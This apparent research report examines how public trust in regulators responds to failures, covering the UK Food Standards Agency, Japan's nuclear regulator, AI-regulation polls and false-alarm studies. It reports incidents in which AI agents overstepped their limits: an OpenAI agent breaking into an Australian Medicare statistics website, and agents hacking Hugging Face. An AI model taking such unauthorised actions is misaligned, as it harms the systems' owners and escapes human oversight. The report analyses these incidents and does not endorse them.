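| Consumer attitudes survey, five years to 2006/07 | An organisation they can trust | 44% | 61% |
| Quarterly tracker, September 2008 to March 2010 | An organisation they can trust | 50% | 50% |
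| Food and You 2, late 2022 to mid-2025 | Trust it to do its job | 78% | 79% |

The figures come from the agency's own surveys, and only those within a row are comparable. The difference between the 61 per cent in the Food Standards Agency's *Annual Report 2006/07* (2007) and the 50 per cent in the second survey comes from changes in sampling and question order, not from a scandal in 2008. Atkinson (2010), in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, reports that trust fell from 48 to 44 per cent in three months and rose to 50 per cent three months later, and thinks the cause was probably the way the survey asked the question. The 2025 figures also disagree. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and You 2* (2026) found that 79 per cent of people who knew something about the agency trusted it, while its *Consumer Insights Tracker* found 63 per cent in a similar group in September 2025.

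### Did the reforms cause the recovery?

The surveys show that the new agency gained trust in its early years. It had not existed during the crisis, so it had no trust to regain, and the surveys did not ask the same questions about the ministry it replaced. The early gain seems to have come mostly from people who had previously had no opinion of it. Between 2000 and 2002, the share who were confident in the agency rose by ten points, while the share who were not very confident fell only from 11 to 10 per cent. Over the same two years, the share who had heard of the agency rose from 58 to 76 per cent.

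Independence was the central idea of the reform, yet in 2002 only a third of the public thought the agency's information was independent and unbiased. The National Audit Office reports that 28 per cent thought the information reflected the government's views and 23 per cent the food industry's. Many people evidently became confident in the agency without being convinced it was independent.

The danger was also fading, so any regulator might have become more popular in those years. Deaths from the human form of the disease peaked in 2000, the year the agency opened. Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines* reports that the share of people worried about BSE fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 45 per cent in 2002. In Atkinson's tracker, a different survey, the share was 16 per cent by 2010.

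Supermarkets and food producers had their own reasons to win customers back. *Recuperating from BSE* (Wales, Harvey and Warde, 2006) examines how the UK came to report the highest trust in food safety after being at the centre of Europe's worst food scare. It covers the response of retailers and the supply chain as well as the new Food Standards Agency (FSA). Shoppers visit a supermarket every week and may never think about the regulator, so part of the recovery may have had little to do with the FSA.

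Some of the agency's critics were not won over either. In 2005 it invited Brenda Dean, a member of the House of Lords, to review its first five years. Krebs emphasises that most of the 125 organisations and individuals who commented thought it had lived up to its promises. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* instead highlights a widespread loss of confidence in the agency's judgement and independence, because it supported genetically modified food and criticised organic food. Both accounts can be true, because an agency that publishes its opinions gives people more to disagree with, even when it keeps its promises.

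The reforms still deserve some credit. In 2005 an illegal dye turned up in more than 550 food products, a scare that might have revived memories of BSE. The agency's trust rating still rose over the five years to 2006/07. The rise took years, as Slovic's asymmetry principle would predict.

An agency's independence does not protect it from a general decline in public trust. In the Food and You 2 survey, trust in the Food Standards Agency (FSA) fell from 78 per cent in late 2022 to 69 per cent in mid-2024, then recovered. *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, a report for the agency by the polling company Ipsos, notes that the decline began alongside a general fall in trust in government. Confidence in farmers, factories and restaurants also dipped in 2023, so a mistake by the agency is an unlikely explanation. Trust in Australian public services after Robodebt was just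 as hard to connect to any one event.

### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. That ministry had the same conflict between an industry's interests and public safety as Britain's agriculture ministry. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

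Japan's reform resembled Britain's. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and they make decisions independently of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The authority broadcasts its meetings online. It wrote stricter safety standards, which every reactor had to meet before restarting. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga.

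Japanese pollsters have asked far more about reactors than about the regulator. In polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, opponents of restarting reactors outnumbered supporters for more than a decade after the Fukushima accident, often by about two to one. In February 2023, 51 per cent supported restarts and 42 per cent opposed them, the first majority in favour since the accident. The sharp rise in electricity prices after Russia invaded Ukraine probably explains the change better than a sudden growth of trust in the regulator, which was already ten years old.

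These polls show that creating an independent and open regulator did not quickly persuade most people to accept the reactors it approved. They are a poor measure of trust in the regulator, though, because someone can think the Nuclear Regulation Authority is honest and capable and still not want reactors in a country with so many earthquakes.

The difference from Britain may be partly due to the kind of decision each body is known for. The British agency mostly warns people about food and helps them choose it. In 2025, 92 per cent of people in Food Standards Agency research had seen the hygiene rating stickers that restaurants display, and 55 per cent had checked a rating in the past year. People can use the agency's information often and at little risk. The Japanese authority is best known for declaring reactors safe enough to restart. Each declaration approves the use of the same technology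 that failed, and people who oppose nuclear power may hold it against the regulator.

The harm also lasted longer in Japan. More than 100,000 people left their homes after the accident, some areas remained closed for years, and dismantling the plant will take decades. British shoppers could go back to eating beef and gradually forget about BSE. Many of the new Japanese authority's staff had worked for the old one, which gave sceptics a reason to doubt that much had changed. The comparison covers only two countries, and the survey questions differed between them, so it can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

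### More trust or deserved trust?

Raising trust may be the wrong aim. If an overseer is still careless, people are safer when they distrust it. An agency that gains trust without improving its work makes the public more vulnerable, because more people will rely on approvals that mean little.

The experiments on words partly support this objection. In the Danish study, one of the two most effective replies was that the regulator had worked within acceptable standards. Participants had no way to check this, and a negligent regulator could have made the same claim. DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector* cites research in which denial repaired trust better than an apology after a breach of integrity. This gives a guilty organisation a reason to lie, although the paper warns that people may see a denial as a further offence.

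A reply should raise trust only if a careless overseer would be less likely to give it. Take Priya, whose belief that her regulator was diligent fell to 0.44 after software it had approved harmed patients. The regulator promises to hire more inspectors. If diligent and lax regulators are equally likely to promise this, she should stay at 0.44. Suppose that a year later an outside auditor confirms that the inspectors are at work, and that Priya would expect this from 90 per cent of diligent regulators but only 30 per cent of lax ones. Her belief should then rise:

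(0.44 × 0.9) / (0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.3) ≈ 0.70

The same reasoning supports reforms that make failure easier to see. When a board meets in public, critics can catch it making bad decisions, which is a greater risk for a careless board than for a careful one.

In its report for the Food Standards Agency, Ipsos says that trust alone may not reflect how trustworthy a large institution is, and that regulators must choose whether to pursue trust or trustworthiness. Some of the public bodies it interviewed don't treat public trust as a core measure of their performance. But a regulator can't ignore trust altogether, because a warning about contaminated food protects only the people who believe it. Ipsos therefore suggests that a regulator could focus on groups whose distrust leads them to take risks or ignore advice in a crisis.

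It is hard to judge whether the FSA deserved its early gains in public confidence. In 2003, when confidence had already risen by ten points, the National Audit Office said the agency had not yet faced a major real emergency and told it to assess more systematically whether its work made food safer. By the agency's count, laboratory reports of the main kinds of food poisoning fell by about 19 per cent between 2000 and 2006. The agency gave much of the credit to the food industry, so the fall is better evidence that food became safer than that the agency caused the improvement.

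## Whom do people trust to oversee AI, and have recent incidents changed that?

Britain's Food Standards Agency and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced bodies that had already failed, but many of the bodies that might oversee AI are new or do not exist yet. Pollsters therefore often ask about overseers with no record to judge. The polls provide strong evidence that most people want more regulation of AI, much less evidence about whom they trust to regulate it, and almost none about whether a particular incident has changed that trust.

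### Expectations of governments that use AI

In 2025 the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI in the future. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a score of 6 or more as confident. The table gives the average across countries.

| Outcome | Confident |
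|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People trusted AI's efficiency more than the safeguards around it. They were almost evenly split on whether officials would keep the final say, with 36 per cent not confident that they would.

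The largest group, 35 per cent, was confident of none of the six outcomes. The OECD calls these people very sceptical, but that label is too strong, because someone who chose the midpoint of the scale every time would fall into the same group. About a quarter of the answers were neutral or "don't know", and many of these people may have had no opinion about something they had never knowingly encountered.

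People who trust their government tend to expect more from its use of AI, but people in high-trust countries are not consistently more optimistic about it. In Norway, where trust in institutions is usually high, more than 40 per cent of people had low confidence in the government's use of AI.

Most of these questions are about the government's own use of AI. A 2024 OECD survey included a question closer to oversight, and 44 per cent of respondents were confident that governments would use AI to assess benefit applications only when it was safe and trustworthy to do so. The 2025 survey also found that people who expect their government to regulate new technologies appropriately are more optimistic about its use of AI, though this is only a correlation.

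### American polls in autumn 2026

American pollsters asked more directly about regulation. Quinnipiac University questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) covers a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey of voters published in the same week. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the main result of a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 7 October. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked the most detailed questions about overseers in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October.

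A person can want more regulation without trusting the government to regulate well, and can distrust AI companies without wanting new rules. These polls therefore measure separate attitudes, though news reports tend to treat them as measures of the same one.

| Attitude | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting regulation | Navigator Research | 66% want more regulation of AI, 12% want less |
| Wanting regulation | Quinnipiac | 91% think it important for the US to establish guardrails |
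| Wanting regulation | Harvard CAPS/Harris | 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI |
| Trusting overseers | Navigator Research | 48% choose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% an international organisation |
| Trusting overseers | Reuters/Ipsos | Most voters think the administration and Congress take AI risks too lightly |
| Trusting AI companies | Quinnipiac | 74% do not trust the companies' leaders |
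| Trusting AI companies | Navigator Research | 21% choose AI companies as regulators |

An AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). This figure measures worry about the pace of AI, which may lead people to want regulation but is not the same as wanting it.

The best-supported finding is that people want more regulation of AI. Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent) told Navigator they wanted this. So did 62 per cent of people who use AI often, which suggests that the demand does not come only from people who avoid the technology.

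Distrust of AI companies is also well established. In August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported that surveys in Europe and the United States had found that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself.

Trust in overseers is harder to judge from these polls. Navigator asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, so the answers show how the options rank but not how much people trust them. Someone who thinks all the options are poor could still pick the three least bad, although 17 per cent chose to reject the whole list.

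The format also helps explain why 74 per cent of voters in one poll wanted a government agency to regulate AI, while only 33 per cent in another put a new federal agency among their three choices. A person can support such an agency and still prefer three other bodies.

The two most popular choices had an advantage because neither was a particular organisation. Some outside evaluators already review AI companies, but the "independent experts" option named none of them, and the proposed agency does not exist yet, so it has no record of failure. Once it exists, it will have a politically appointed head and will make decisions that some people dislike. Americans' confidence in air safety agencies seems to have depended partly on which party held the presidency, and Republicans and Democrats might likewise differ in their confidence in an AI agency.

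### Wanting regulation from a government one distrusts

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters thought the government was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and most also wanted it to write new rules. These views can be consistent, because whether regulation seems worthwhile depends on how much harm people expect without it as well as on how good they expect the regulator to be.

Suppose Elena believes that AI companies would release 10 dangerous systems a year if nobody regulated them, and that a government regulator would stop 40 per cent of these. She expects regulation to prevent four dangerous releases a year. After reading about several incidents, she thinks the companies would release 20 dangerous systems. She also loses some confidence in the regulator and now expects it to stop only 30 per cent. Regulation would then prevent six:

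20 × 0.3 = 6, compared with 10 × 0.4 = 4

Her confidence in the regulator has fallen by a quarter, but the benefit she expects from regulation has risen by half. If the incidents had raised her estimate only from 10 to 12 dangerous systems, the expected benefit would have fallen to 3.6. An incident therefore increases demand for oversight when it raises people's estimate of the danger proportionally more than it lowers their confidence in the overseer.

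The calculation assumes that a weak regulator is better than none. Someone who expects a weak regulator to protect the largest companies from competitors, or to give false reassurance, might reasonably prefer none. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, Americans with more trust in government were more inclined to favour regulating AI. If that relationship still holds, a large enough fall in trust in government could eventually weaken support for regulation.

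Published totals cannot show how many people are like Elena. Navigator asked the same people whether they wanted more regulation and whom they trusted to provide it, so a table combining the two answers would show directly how many of those who trusted none of the options still wanted more regulation.

### Did incidents change American opinion?

The share of Americans who told Navigator they wanted more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above about four points, so the rise is probably real.

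Concern about AI as a political issue grew faster. The share of people who put it among the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus rose from 7 per cent in December to 11 per cent in August, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. It rose fastest after July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

But many other things happened in those months. According to Claims Journal, candidates from both parties were campaigning against AI expansion before the midterm elections, and people were angry about electricity prices, which they blamed on data centres. The head of the AI company Anthropic had promised to slow the development of its most advanced models. On 29 September, President Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including safety assessments by third parties.

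Quinnipiac's results are a reason to doubt that security incidents explain most of the change. The share of people who would oppose a new data centre in their community rose from 65 per cent in March to 72 per cent in September. Someone who objects to a data centre because of electricity bills has no obvious reason to object more after an AI agent hacks a company. The increase suggests that opinion was turning against AI in general, although the incidents may have contributed.

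None of these polls reported an earlier figure for trust in a particular overseer, so they can show that more people wanted oversight, but not whether trust in the bodies that might provide it had changed.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia is better suited to looking for such a change, because it was disclosed on a clear date and involved several government bodies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament on 23 November 2026.

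Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

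The website belonged to Services Australia, which runs Medicare and Centrelink, the benefits agency behind Robodebt. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach while reviewing billions of earlier runs. It reported the breach on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that assesses AI risks, heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

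The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI reported it only after 83 days, though the company may not have known about it until August. Counting only from 12 August, OpenAI accounts for 29 days of delay and the government for nine. An observer would have good reason to blame OpenAI more, but also some reason to ask why an urgent report went unread and then took so long to reach the people in charge.

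### Whom politicians and the press blamed

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported on 24 September that officials were furious about the months of delay. OpenAI largely accepted the criticism. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

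Journalists and outside experts spread the responsibility more widely. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, wrote that the breach had exposed gaps in Australia's own cyber defences and oversight. In The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026), experts responded by calling for urgent regulation, which implies that the existing rules were too weak. *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asked who was in control of AI agents.

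On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes this as a response to the incident, though The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests the government was already taking a harder line on AI before the disclosure. The regulator would be able to fine companies that do not report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute.

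Ministers defended the existing overseers while announcing a new one. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said a government review had found the agencies overseeing cybersecurity to be "among the best in the world at what they do". The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not the full report, so the public had to take its word about its own agencies. Albanese suggested that the full report was withheld for national security reasons. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and how anyone would know the testers were capable.

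No Australian body had approved the agent involved in the incident, so no Australian inspector could have missed its faults. On the Bayesian account, people should blame Services Australia for leaving its website vulnerable, and perhaps the government for not requiring OpenAI to report the breach sooner, but they should blame the AI Safety Institute very little.

### Australian opinion before and after the breach

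The nearest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from the Lowy Institute, which has asked Australians whether AI's potential benefits outweigh its potential risks to society. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in March 2026. The March survey covered 2,013 people, according to Property Update. In November, about seven weeks after the breach became public, the share was 65 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

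Almost all of the increase therefore happened before the agent broke into the website, and the one-point rise afterwards could easily be due to chance. Lyons-Jones, who works on the Lowy poll, adds that the earlier increase was uniform across age, education and income groups. The breach is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on general attitudes to AI.

The question could still miss a smaller effect because it offers only two answers. Nearly two-thirds of people already thought the risks were greater, and they would give the same answer in November even if the breach had made them much more worried. The question is also about AI and society, so a person could lose all confidence in Services Australia without changing their answer.

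Other surveys confirm that Australians were worried well before September. The Australian National University asked more than 12,000 people about 15 possible threats in surveys conducted in November 2024 and July 2025. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) reports that the use of AI to attack Australians and their businesses was among the five most serious concerns in July 2025.

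Distrust of OpenAI was already growing before the disclosure, according to Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow*, published in August 2026. Its next release, *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust grows for key supermarkets*, reported in November that distrust of technology brands was also growing. A researcher who looked only at the November release might blame the breach for a trend that began before it.

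Trust in the overseers is the largest gap. A February 2026 survey by Minderoo (2026), an Australian philanthropic foundation, found that only 9 per cent of people had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the government's National AI Plan, so few people could have lost trust in the institute. Once told about these initiatives, most people thought they could be effective, which again suggests that people give an overseer with no record the benefit of the doubt. In the same survey, 69 per cent preferred strict rules for AI to minimal ones when those were the only options, so demand for regulation was already strong before the breach.

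No published poll seems to have asked Australians whom they blamed, or how much they trusted Services Australia or the AI Safety Institute before and after the disclosure. The most damaging evidence about the government's own delays came out on 23 November, after the Lowy result, so people who answered that survey could not have taken the unread email into account.

### A study that could separate the causes

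A panel survey could show whether an incident like this lowers trust in overseers. In the Dutch study of the financial regulator's mistake, the researchers knew in advance when the bad news would appear. Nobody can schedule a survey just before an unexpected AI failure, so the panel would have to answer questions regularly, perhaps every two months.

In every round, people would use the same seven-point scale to rate their trust in an AI product, the company that makes it, the agencies that use it and the body that oversees it. They would also rate an overseer in an unrelated field, such as food safety. The researchers would ask separately whether people wanted stricter rules. After a failure, they would ask what people had heard and whom they held responsible. They could include an invented incident among those they ask about, to identify people who claim to have heard of everything.

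The table shows how this would work, with invented changes in trust after a breach.

| Trust in | People who heard of the breach | People who did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| The AI regulator | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| The food regulator | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The last column excludes any general decline in trust, as the comparison of Pakistani districts does. In this example, the breach lowers trust in the AI regulator, but it lowers trust in the company three times as much, so trust has not shifted from the company to its overseer. The breach does not lower trust in the food regulator, which means the distrust has not spread to oversight in general.

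As with the Selmayr affair, people who followed the story might differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers could randomly choose some panel members to receive a short factual account of the incident as soon as it became public. Many of the others would hear about it anyway, so the comparison would understate the effect, but the researchers would not mistake the effect of an election or a rise in electricity prices for that of the breach.

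The Selmayr affair lowered trust in the European Commission by at most a fifth of a standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half that size, the panel would need about 1,600 people in each group. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers could reduce this to about 800 per group, if answers from one round to the next had a correlation of 0.7.

In Australia, survey rounds in early September, October and December 2026 would have measured the effects of the two disclosures separately. The first was mainly about OpenAI's conduct, and the second showed that the government had also been slow. If trust in Services Australia had fallen only after the second, people would have been judging the agency by its own conduct. A fall of the same size after the first would suggest that they had begun to distrust it simply because it was involved.

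## Are safety warnings still believed after an earlier failure or false alarm?

Surveys usually ask how much people trust an overseer in general, but an overseer protects people only if they act on its warnings and all-clears. A miss is a danger the overseer failed to flag, or a system it passed that then did harm. A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur. People have most reason to doubt the next all-clear after a miss, and the next warning after a false alarm.

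### What a warning is worth

Suppose 10 per cent of AI systems are dangerous, and an overseer issues warnings for 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it issues 80 correct warnings and 45 false alarms, so a system that draws a warning has a 64 per cent chance of being dangerous (80/125). It clears the other 875 systems, of which 20 are dangerous, so a cleared system has a 2.3 per cent chance of being dangerous (20/875).

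The table shows what happens if a mistake changes people's view of the overseer.

| What people have seen | Dangers they think it catches | Safe systems they think it flags | Risk after a warning | Risk after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| A miss | 40% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
| False alarms | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |

After the miss, people see nearly three times as much risk when they get an all-clear, and a warning has about a quarter less effect on them. After the false alarms, a warning has half as much effect, while their response to an all-clear hardly changes.

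People may also treat a mistake as evidence of how the overseer usually behaves. A regulator that is reluctant to issue warnings will miss many dangers, but when it does warn, the danger is probably real. If people think that 10 per cent of systems are dangerous, and that the regulator catches 40 per cent of those and flags only 1 per cent of safe ones, then a warning implies an 82 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. Britain's 1996 warning about mad cow disease was convincing partly because the government had long called beef safe.

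A miss can also make people think that dangerous systems are more common. If they now believe that 20 per cent of systems are dangerous and that the overseer catches 40 per cent of these, a warning means a 67 per cent risk, slightly more than before the miss. An all-clear still leaves a 14 per cent risk. After a miss, people may therefore believe the overseer's next warning but ignore its next reassurance.

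People can doubt a warning and still act on it. A 31 per cent risk is worth acting on if the precaution works and its burden is less than 31 per cent of the loss it would prevent. Sheltering from a tornado for half an hour easily meets that test, but withdrawing software that millions of people use might not.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied whether people still believe warnings after a false alarm in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In the basic experiment, the experimenter threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. The volunteers showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. Breznitz called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect. People who are less afraid may still take precautions, so later researchers have measured decisions as well as fear.

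LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked 388 students to manage road maintenance through 60 imaginary winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of game money on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze. A computer advised most of them to salt whenever the chance of frost reached a certain level. LeClerc set that level low for some groups, which produced many false alarms, and high for others, which produced many misses.

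| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts missed, out of 18 | Trust (1 to 6) | Influence on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

In the last column, 1.00 means that students who saw the advice acted in line with it no more often than students who never saw it would have by chance. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, even though the computer then missed more frosts, but the advice that students trusted most had no influence on what they did. If the same is true of overseers, a rise in measured trust after they issue fewer warnings would not show that people are more willing to act on those warnings.

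The experiment is a weak test of the fable because even the most restrained version of the computer was wrong in more than half its recommendations, and because the students were in no danger from ice.

Telling students the actual chance of frost helped more than reducing false alarms. When the computer advised salting at a 20 per cent chance of frost or higher, adding the probability raised the advice's influence from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved the students' decisions. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent to reduce false alarms, without giving probabilities, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) later published the experiment as a journal article, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*.

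### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The proportion varies by area, so researchers can test whether people in areas with more false alarms are less protected when a tornado does arrive.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so the link between false alarms and behaviour is inferred from the casualties.

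Two surveys tried to measure how people behaved, and their results disagree. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), interviewers telephoned 804 people within about a month of severe weather in their county. People were less likely to have taken any protective action in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. The study estimated that a share ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 per cent lower odds of taking action.

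The respondents did not seem to know that false alarms were common. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most of the counties more than half the warnings had been false. People are unlikely to have reacted to a failure rate they had not noticed. They may have become less alarmed without thinking about the reason, or the counties may have differed in some other way. The respondents came from only 17 events, so the result depends on very few local rates. Only 11 per cent of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

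In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) did not replicate the finding that false alarms make people less likely to take protective action. On average, respondents thought that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, but the actual rate in their counties was about 87 per cent. The actual rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

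Of the same respondents, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to warnings and follow directions after a false alarm, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess future warnings. Respondents also reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come. But people are poor judges of their own future behaviour, and these respondents were recalling tornadoes that might have happened long before. About 30 per cent lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. When almost everyone has experienced a very high false alarm rate, a survey can't easily detect the effect of a lower one.

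In LeClerc and Joslyn's road experiment, false alarms significantly reduced trust across all four versions of the computer. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as further evidence against a cry-wolf effect, and the realistic comparison, between advice at 20 and 30 per cent, supports that reading.

According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to future warnings. The study measured how people intended to respond, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than Trainor's interviews.

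Together, the tornado studies make a moderate false alarm effect plausible but don't establish its size. They give little support to the idea that everyone stops responding to warnings after false alarms, as in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf."

Repeated false alarms can make people less willing to act on a warning. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, a siren that warns of a dam failure has repeatedly sounded by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, though she admitted that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

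The kind of false alarm may explain why Carnation's residents gave up on warnings while most people under tornado warnings have not. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good reason, and a few of these spoke of lies. People can usually see the storm behind a tornado warning and understand why forecasters were worried, but they see no such reason for a siren set off by a fault. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) similarly advises that one false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened, though repeated false alarms are more damaging.

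Fear of false alarms can also do harm before the public has lost any trust. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010, the crew had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at three in the morning (Ugarov et al., 2026, *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*).

Weather forecasters have made a milder version of this choice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they now require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that this approach had merit. But Simmons and Sutter had estimated that the benefit of fewer false alarms and the harm from more missed tornadoes roughly cancel out, so an overseer cannot assume that warning less often will save lives.

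### Forgiving a warning, doubting a reassurance

People seem to judge overseers more by whether they were careful than by whether they were right. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which 64 participants read about eight events at a nuclear power station and rated how each would change their trust, from −3 to +3. In each event, the managers either saw danger or did not, were either right or wrong, and either told the public or kept quiet.

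Trust rose by 0.37 points on average after events in which managers had treated a situation as dangerous, whether or not the danger was real, and fell by about 0.96 after events in which they had treated it as safe. (The paper prints 1.96, but this does not fit its other averages.) The average change was −0.19 when the managers' judgement was correct and −0.39 when it was incorrect, which was not a significant difference.

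The most surprising result was that a false alarm raised trust when managers admitted it, and by more than a correct warning did. In the example, managers shut down the plant and warned residents, but the cause turned out to be a faulty warning system. Only a miss that managers concealed severely damaged trust. An admitted miss reduced trust much less, even though it involved a toxic leak.

Other evidence supports this finding. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) reports two experiments with the same pattern, and *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) found support for the underlying theory across three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. In one of White and Eiser's studies, when a particular doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, participants also lost some trust in doctors generally,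 though less than in that doctor.

These experiments probably understate how much false alarms can damage trust, since participants only read about one false alarm at a time and did not have to leave their homes because of it. Eiser and White expected a different result when the false alarm itself does harm, as when police shoot an innocent person they mistake for a suicide bomber. A false warning about an AI system could fall between these cases, because it might seriously harm a business that depends on the system without affecting people who have never used it.

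People find evidence of danger more believable than evidence of safety. *Better Negative than Positive?* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2001) reports three studies in which people had more confidence in research that found a health risk than in research that found little or none, regardless of how credible the source was. In one of the studies, people trusted animal tests of a food additive more when the tests suggested harm. People may therefore believe an overseer's all-clear less readily than its warnings, even if the overseer has never made a mistake.

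Whether people believe a safety warning depends on what they already think, as with news about the nuclear and pharmaceutical industries. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) tested messages about food additives. According to Eiser and White, bad news about colourings had a larger effect than good news only among people who already disliked them, while good news about vitamins tended to have a larger effect than bad news. If the same holds for AI, people who already think its risks outweigh its benefits should be more likely to believe warnings, and enthusiasts should be more likely to believe all-clears.

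### The vaccine pauses of 2021

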